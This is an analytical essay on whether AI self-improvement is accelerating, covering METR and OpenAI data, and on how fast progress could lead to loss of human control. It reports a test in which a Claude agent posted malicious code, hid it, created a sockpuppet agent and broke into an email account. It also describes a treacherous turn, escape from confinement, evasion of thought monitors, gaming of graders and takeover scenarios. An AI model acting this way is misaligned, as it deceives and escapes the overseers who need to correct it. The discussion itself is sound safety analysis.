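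One argument that self-improvement would level off was that ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that the chip industry needed over 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same rate.

This is strong evidence against Solomonoff's assumption that a fixed number of researchers could keep up the pace. But it does not show that returns were below the threshold, because returns to research can stay high while ideas get much harder to find. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times. That gives an r of about 5, far above 1. Larger budgets and better computers explain some of the growth in transistor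 counts. Each new generation of chips also needs new factories, so an explosion in chip research would be slower than one in software.

Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. The best reply is Ord's point about scales. A steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so the same record can be described as linear or exponential. To choose between them, researchers would have to know how much each gain helps with AI research, which a chess rating does not measure.

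Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is stronger. A process cannot go faster than its slowest essential part, and physical limits on chips, energy and experiments will eventually stop any explosion. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system, unlike the uranium in a reactor, would look for ways around an obstacle. It might replace a slow experiment with a simulation, or buy more computers. This would work for only some obstacles, and nobody has shown that the remaining ones would always leave room for faster progress.

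Bottlenecks might rule out an explosion in the mathematical sense but still let progress become much faster. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Exponential growth would stay exponential, but people would have one year to adjust to progress that would otherwise have taken a decade.

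## Evidence from AI research in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and make research decisions. Research may not have sped up as a result, because people may spend the time they save on checking the models' work. Even if it has, the speedup may be a one-time increase, like that of learner B, whose rate doubled once and then stayed the same.

There is good evidence that AI does research tasks and some evidence that it makes research faster. It is still unclear whether the gains build on one another.

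### Research tasks

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines a day to the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared the decisions Claude and human researchers made in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

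When AI lets researchers write eight times as much code, their research speeds up by less than that, because writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project takes about 56% as long, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, since a model may write a long program where a person would have written a short one.

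In tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a wider survey estimated a factor of 1.4 to 2. Such estimates are unreliable. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI had made experienced programmers less productive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

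OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds them useful, but the growth figure doesn't show how large the share became, since a 100-fold rise could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as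 Fast* (2026).

The public part of the assessment centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it does not account for every choice METR had to make in the analysis. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research on messier problems may have sped up less.

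The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise steady trend, but he argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Including the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

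METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the guess means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. It may, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

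In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of slightly under 2x, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

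The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

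### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

During pretraining, the first stage of its development, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a short piece of text. *Pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

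GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the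 new one.

The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier period was so slow. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Before that, loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart, so the recent rate is at most about twice the rate between those two models.

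In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI may simply have been catching up. In this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used spare computing power. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

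The measurement is also open to doubt, because OpenAI's test sample is small and the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Even an accurate loss figure misses much of what makes a model capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also pointed out that loss leaves out this stage when he published his company's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

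Two capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Without an established explanation, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should not be read as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

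Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to them. That would be an example of the loop in which AI helps to improve AI, but it is a forecast.

### Whether the gains sustain themselves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, offers a way to estimate the strength of the loop. They split it into three links, each measured as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power if

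return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. They set it at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into research had both been roughly tripling every year. They used the Epoch index to put the last link at about 6.5. The middle link must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise productivity by that much.

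Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised it by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, each point raised it by about 4%.

Both figures are below the threshold, but the threshold depends heavily on the inputs. The same paper lists another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, since companies now run so many coding agents. Changing these inputs one at a time gives very different thresholds:

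| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

In the second row, a gain of 9% a point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each point would have raised productivity by 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

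Such acceleration might still be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. AI might also get much better at tasks that computers can check, such as optimising code, without improving as quickly at other work. Progress could then speed up inside AI companies but have much less effect on the rest of the economy.

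Computing power could also be a bottleneck. One study the paper cites found that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new algorithms mainly help large models, AI researchers could invent them faster than companies could build the computers to use them.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the growing use of AI in research and forecasts as evidence for acceleration. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave it 8%.

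However, algorithm optimisation by AI alone may soon run into diminishing returns, and much past progress may have come from better training data. Some ways of improving data, such as filtering out poor text, may work only once, though AI might keep designing new tasks for reinforcement learning. Political opposition could also slow progress. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

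### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on 27 September. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

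Naam argued that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than benchmarks, so impressive figures about AI's work translate into much less actual progress. Research also gets harder as it advances, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. Better AI may be one of those resources, in which case AI could do more and more of the research without making it any faster. Naam saw no signs of acceleration and thought OpenAI's data showed that the feedback loop of AI improving AI was weak. He added that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

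Naam's view that progress was not accelerating now looks doubtful. METR published its estimate of 1.9 less than six weeks later, and even the figure that includes all developers is 1.4. If AI were only preventing a slowdown, the pace should not have risen. But one of METR's alternative analyses gave just 1.1, so the evidence does not clearly refute him.

His estimate of the loop's strength is better supported. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, and AI has multiplied that effort by 1.7, as METR's figures imply. If that gain was spread evenly over 16 points on the index, the pace rose by about 3.4% a point, less than a quarter of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, the pace rose by about 6.9% a point, still less than half of what they require.

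So AI could nearly double the pace of research even though the loop is too weak to sustain itself. How far the loop falls short depends on the threshold, taken here to be 15%. If the true threshold is 7%, the second figure is almost high enough.

### Rival explanations for the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But AI companies also use a great deal of computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that includes it:

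software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples the amount of research labour and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If computing power triples too, progress becomes three times as fast. When a company's researchers speed up, it has good reason to buy more computing power so they can test more ideas. Karthik Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

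Some of that computing power may result from better AI. More capable models can bring in more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and training data, which help produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It can also speed up progress, but probably more slowly, since someone has to build the chips and data centres. Investors can provide the money before AI has sped up research at all.

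Another possible cause is a change in training methods. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread with later additions, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came from the same change, made later. If so, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and progressed at a steady rate before and after.

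Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the earlier acceleration came at about the same time as reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power to answer questions. Progress sped up on three of its four measures. It did not speed up on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because recent training had not focused on such conditions. This is evidence that training methods contributed to the earlier acceleration, but it does not show what caused Anthropic's.

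The explanations make different predictions:

| Main cause | What should happen to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| New training method | It rises once and then stays at about the new level |
| Backlog of unused research | It rises, then falls back when the backlog runs out |
| More money, staff, computing power or training data | It rises and falls with the growth of those resources |
| Self-reinforcing loop | It keeps rising even if outside resources stop growing |

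Several causes may act at once, and a trend line alone will rarely separate them. To measure how much a newer model speeds up research, companies could run a version of the swap test, giving similar research teams either an older or a newer model and the same computing power. They could then check whether each new generation of models produces a larger speed-up than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the labour and computing power that teams receive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

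The next year of data will also help. If Anthropic's pace doubled only once, the company should again make about as much progress in the next year as it used to make in two. If the pace doubles again, it should make as much as it used to make in about four.

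## From rapid improvement to loss of human control

AI systems could improve very quickly and still do what people ask. If a company's models became ten times better every month, people might lose control of them, or the company might just have much better products. Anyone who predicts a loss of control needs three further premises:

- The system's goals differ from what people want.
- The system gains the means to pursue those goals even if people resist.
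- People notice the problem, or act on it, too late to correct it.

Fast improvement mainly raises the risk that people will correct a system too late, because it leaves them less time. It may also give the system the means to escape control, since a more capable system can find more ways around a safeguard. But it doesn't explain why the system's goals would differ from its makers'. With the wrong goals and enough power, a system could be dangerous even if it took fifty years to build. Even a system that appeared overnight could be harmless if it shared its makers' goals.

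### Vinge on confinement and competition

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, also circulated as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge thought Good had described the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good hoped the machine would be docile, but Vinge replied that a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

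Some people hoped to lock a superhuman machine away and use only its answers. Vinge objected by asking readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner would do about two years' worth of thinking in one minute of the jailers' time. Vinge argued that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

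Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He believed that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. He thought competition would also prevent any government from stopping the process, because if one country banned such machines, another would get them first.

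Vinge discusses the machine's means of escape and whether people could correct it, but he says little about why it would want to escape. His comparison with animals also leaves out an important difference, which is that rabbits did not design humans, while developers choose how to train an AI system and can pause it, copy it and test the copies. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar comparison in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he likened people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. This comparison also leaves out the developers' advantages, since the child cannot pause the adult. How much these advantages help depends on whether people have time to use them and whether the system can hide its aims during the tests.

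The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object to the whole tradition. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. But Good published the argument decades before Vinge, and an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true.

Vinge's claim about competition is easier to test. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by the computer scientist Conitzer (2026), describes a meeting where people compared the race to a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. Some attendees thought the comparison was wrong.

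Both views can be right, depending on the risk. Suppose two countries each value the present situation at 60, winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. If both start, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Chance of catastrophe once anyone starts | If the rival waits | If the rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 for waiting, 90 for starting | 18 for waiting, 54 for starting |
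| 50% | 60 for waiting, 50 for starting | 10 for waiting, 30 for starting |

If the risk is 10%, each country does better by starting, and both end up with 54 instead of 60. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it makes Vinge's pessimism reasonable. If the risk is 50%, each prefers to wait as long as the other does, so an agreement could hold if each side could check on the other. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it, but this is least convincing when the fear is well founded and everyone shares it. An agreement could still fail if one side believes the risk is 10% and the other believes it is 50%, because the first would expect to do better by starting.

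### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on time and lead

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI might become far more intelligent so suddenly that its makers could no longer fix their mistakes. He concluded that a safety method has to work even if they can't monitor the AI, threaten it or rewrite it against its will. They can't rely on controlling its rewards either, because a more intelligent AI might take control of the rewards itself.

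Yudkowsky's example of a mistake came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested teaching machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and to try to produce it. While such an AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to share its makers' aims even though its goal was wrong from the beginning. Once it was powerful, he wrote, it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiling faces.

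In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom added that an AI might hide the difference on purpose. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources. A weak AI that understood this would behave well until it was strong enough to stop behaving well, a change Bostrom called a *treacherous turn*. Good behaviour in tests is then weaker evidence of good goals, and this evidence weakens further as the AI gets better at working out what the testers want.

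Bostrom also argued that one project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. In past technological races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If an intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started.

The same delay matters much more when progress is fast. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

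A lead in research ability would not immediately give a superintelligence power, because people would still control the armies, factories and power stations. Bostrom argued that it could gain influence through hacking, persuasion, planning and new technology. That is plausible for computer networks, which a program can reach directly, but less clear for anything that requires building physical equipment.

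A decisive lead could also leave a few people in control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists the concentration of power as a separate challenge from AI takeover. If the system has the goals its makers intended and obeys its owners, everyone else may still lose their say over the future.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: only one attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more weight on goals than on speed. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI behaves as they want in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and they can't tell from the numbers what goals it has ended up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy.

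They argue that developers will have to solve this problem at the first attempt. Any method of controlling a superintelligence has to be developed on systems too weak to take over. Its first real test comes with a system that can take over, and nobody can try again if the method fails that test.

Their book includes a story about an AI that takes over. Conitzer points out that the AI's thoughts drift into "something of a different language", in which the content changes as well as the words. This gets the AI past safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts, without it having to plan a way around them.

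The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since it would also apply to a superintelligence that people had built slowly. But speed affects how much people can learn from earlier systems. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one will probably work on the next, and small failures will give some warning. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right to answer that there is still a first system that could win, but that doesn't show how different it would be from the one before. Their confidence that everyone would die depends on the difference being large.

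### Hanson and Yudkowsky: one system or a whole economy

Late in 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Both expected machines to transform the economy, but they disagreed about how widely the gains would spread.

Hanson thought that progress came from many small improvements by many people, who copy, sell and leak them to one another. Britain industrialised first, but other countries soon followed, and Britain did not take over the world. He expected AI systems to need a lot of knowledge and many specialised parts, and thought that projects that traded these would overtake any project that worked alone.

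Yudkowsky pointed to an older example, in which human ancestors became more intelligent and chimpanzees got no share of the gains. He thought that a few insights into the design of minds might matter more than a large stock of parts, and that parts from one AI might be useless to another with a different design. A self-improving system would also keep most of the benefit of its improvements, because it would use them directly in its next round of work.

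Developments since 2008 give each of them some support. Today's models need huge amounts of text and computing power, and several companies can build them, which fits Hanson's picture better than the idea of a lone genius program. But one general training method produces skill in writing, mathematics and programming, so AI did not need a separate specialised part for each. Chan and colleagues give figures suggesting that the leading companies are moving at a similar pace. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

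An intelligence explosion could still separate the companies. Ord warns that fast self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make it more likely that the winner takes everything. The gap between companies is therefore worth measuring in capability as well as in months. If the capability gap stays small while progress speeds up, that would support Hanson's view.

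Even if Hanson was right and no single AI system came to dominate, people could still lose control in an economy where many systems do nearly all the work. Hanson later argued that law and property rights could protect people in such an economy, much as they protect retirees. That protection would depend on AI systems continuing to follow the law once people could no longer enforce it.

### How fast self-improvement adds to the danger

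Ord lists other ways recursive self-improvement could be dangerous. The most general is that it may speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, which includes safety research, careful decisions inside companies and society's efforts to understand and respond to AI. AI may speed up a safety experiment, for example, but a parliament will still take months to debate the results.

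Self-improvement could also let one unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. Suppose people need nine months to find and fix such a fault. They can do so before the first successor is finished if a new system arrives once a year, but if one arrives every three months, the faulty AI and its descendants will have built three generations by then. An AI might also pass on a flaw unintentionally, for example if it wrongly rewards confident answers when grading its successor's training.

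Ord's remaining point is that if each new model is a much larger step than the last, society may never see the harm that a moderately powerful AI can do, and so never learn from it. This depends partly on what companies release. A company could build ten generations in a year and release only the last, or release all ten and let outsiders study them, though outsiders would have about five weeks for each.

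None of these dangers requires faster-than-exponential growth. A steady tenfold speed-up would be enough if safety work did not speed up too.

Some people hope that AI can do the safety research too. Conitzer thinks some help from AI is a good idea, but he considers fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction. Building the AI that takes over this research would be the last alignment work that people did themselves, and they would have to get it right. He compares relying on full automation to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football.

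Keeping people in the process does not guarantee control either. Conitzer describes a setup in which people only have to approve each step. They may eventually stop understanding the steps but keep approving them because the AI argues that they are safe. He gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who learns that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI on the design of its successor.

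In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The proposed conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to understanding in depth how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. One person left because he could not imagine any reasonable list.

Conitzer thinks the answers differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured today's AI with much greater skill at hacking and mathematics. Others pictured AI that runs robot factories and sends out space probes, but whose reasons people can still follow. In the most extreme case, the AI understands the world in ways people can't grasp, and its asking for their opinion would be like a person asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security might be enough for the first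 outcome but useless for the last. Conitzer knows of no good argument for expecting one of these outcomes over the others.

### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly that transformation happens. Even if an AI found a promising drug in an afternoon, clinical trials would still take years, because regulators and doctors need to know whether the drug is safe.

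They don't think such delays are always good or permanent. They would like to know, for instance, whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing. They also see alignment as only one of several defences and want more work on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm when some defences fail. Resilience would help whether the harm came from an AI's own goals or from a person misusing it.

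Anthropic staff take a similar view of daily life in *When AI builds itself*, which Conitzer quotes. They write that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates", and expect such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people even if research runs at the speed of computers.

But people could lose control before AI has changed much outside the laboratory. An AI company already has the computers, money, software and staff accounts that a dangerous system would need, and it can do its research without waiting for clinical trials or elections. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a scenario by Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who helped invent training from human feedback. In it, a large group of rogue AI agents gains control of the company that built them and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then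 take over the systems that run on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

Christiano's argument can serve as a reply to Kapoor and colleagues for the early stages, though he did not offer it as one. Slow institutions could protect people from sudden unemployment without protecting a company from its own agents. Bottlenecks matter again once the agents leave the company, because the agents would need electricity, working computers and people or robots to maintain them, and resilient institutions might notice the attack and cut it off. The scenario is stronger if the agents can get what they need by controlling existing systems than if each of these resources takes months to secure.

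The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to running a laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and its results on open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test as models improve. The result is some evidence against a loop that runs without people, but an agent that can't write an acceptable paper might still improve training code or break into an email account.

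In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends his view of AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity in its effects, but says it holds "unless and until" some break such as recursive self-improvement changes the pattern. He says no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if he is right, people could still lose control of an AI after such a milestone, because it would not have to replace the world's workers to escape its developers' control.

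### Christiano's warning

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By *takeover* he meant that AI systems with their own goals would make the decisions humans make today, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

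He bases part of his case on how companies train AI. People or programs grade a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can get a high score by doing what people want, or by doing something that only looks that way to the grader. As models become more capable, they find more ways to get high scores without doing what people want.

Christiano's example, as Field reports it, came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent given a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. It also broke into a maintainer's email account.

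None of this required an intelligence explosion. The agent pursued a goal that people had given it, by means they did not want, and it was skilled enough to deceive and hack. But people found out, and the agent did not gain lasting power. The case supports the premises about goals and, to a small extent, means, but not the premise that people will notice too late.

Christiano's estimate for the coming year depends more on how fast AI improves. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He thinks that during a rapid intelligence explosion, people would quite likely become unable to control the systems they were producing. He put the risk of takeover within the year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions that would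 slow them down.

If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, a takeover risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence, if it arrived, would have a more than 30% chance of leading to takeover within the year. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in 2027 can therefore reject the one-year estimate and still accept most of what Christiano says about control.

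He also argues that an intelligence explosion would leave researchers less time to learn how to control AI. He expects that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Three generations give researchers a year and a half to find better methods if each takes six months, but only three months if an intelligence explosion cuts each to one month. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the explosion.

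Weak security makes it harder to slow down. Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back, someone would steal it, and the company would then feel unable to wait. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Theft would spread the technology, as Hanson expected, but it would give more people a system that nobody could control.

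The main warnings depend on fast progress to different degrees:

| Warning | What has to happen | Would slow progress prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's one-year risk | Superintelligence arrives within about a year | Yes, for that year |
| Models learn to cheat their graders | Training rewards scores, and models outgrow the graders | No, but people would have longer to improve grading |
| Bostrom's decisive lead | One project pulls far ahead before others catch up | Mostly, because rivals would have time to catch up |
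| Yudkowsky and Soares's single attempt | People build an AI that could take over before they can reliably control it | No, unless they use the time to solve the problem |
| Ord's lag in safety work | Capabilities speed up more than safety research and government | Yes, if safety work keeps pace |
| Conitzer's empty approval | AI research becomes too complex for people to judge | Not for certain, since slow work can also be too complex |

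People may not lose control at a single moment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes a visible takeover from the *point of no return*, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return could come first, perhaps while people still appear to be in charge, so people who wait for an obvious takeover before acting may have waited too long. Mowshowitz considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass this point in 2027.

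### How long a judgment of low risk can last

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The company thought it unlikely that its models had strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely that they had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had detected. If they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

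In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in the models' alignment and in Anthropic's safeguards, and called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

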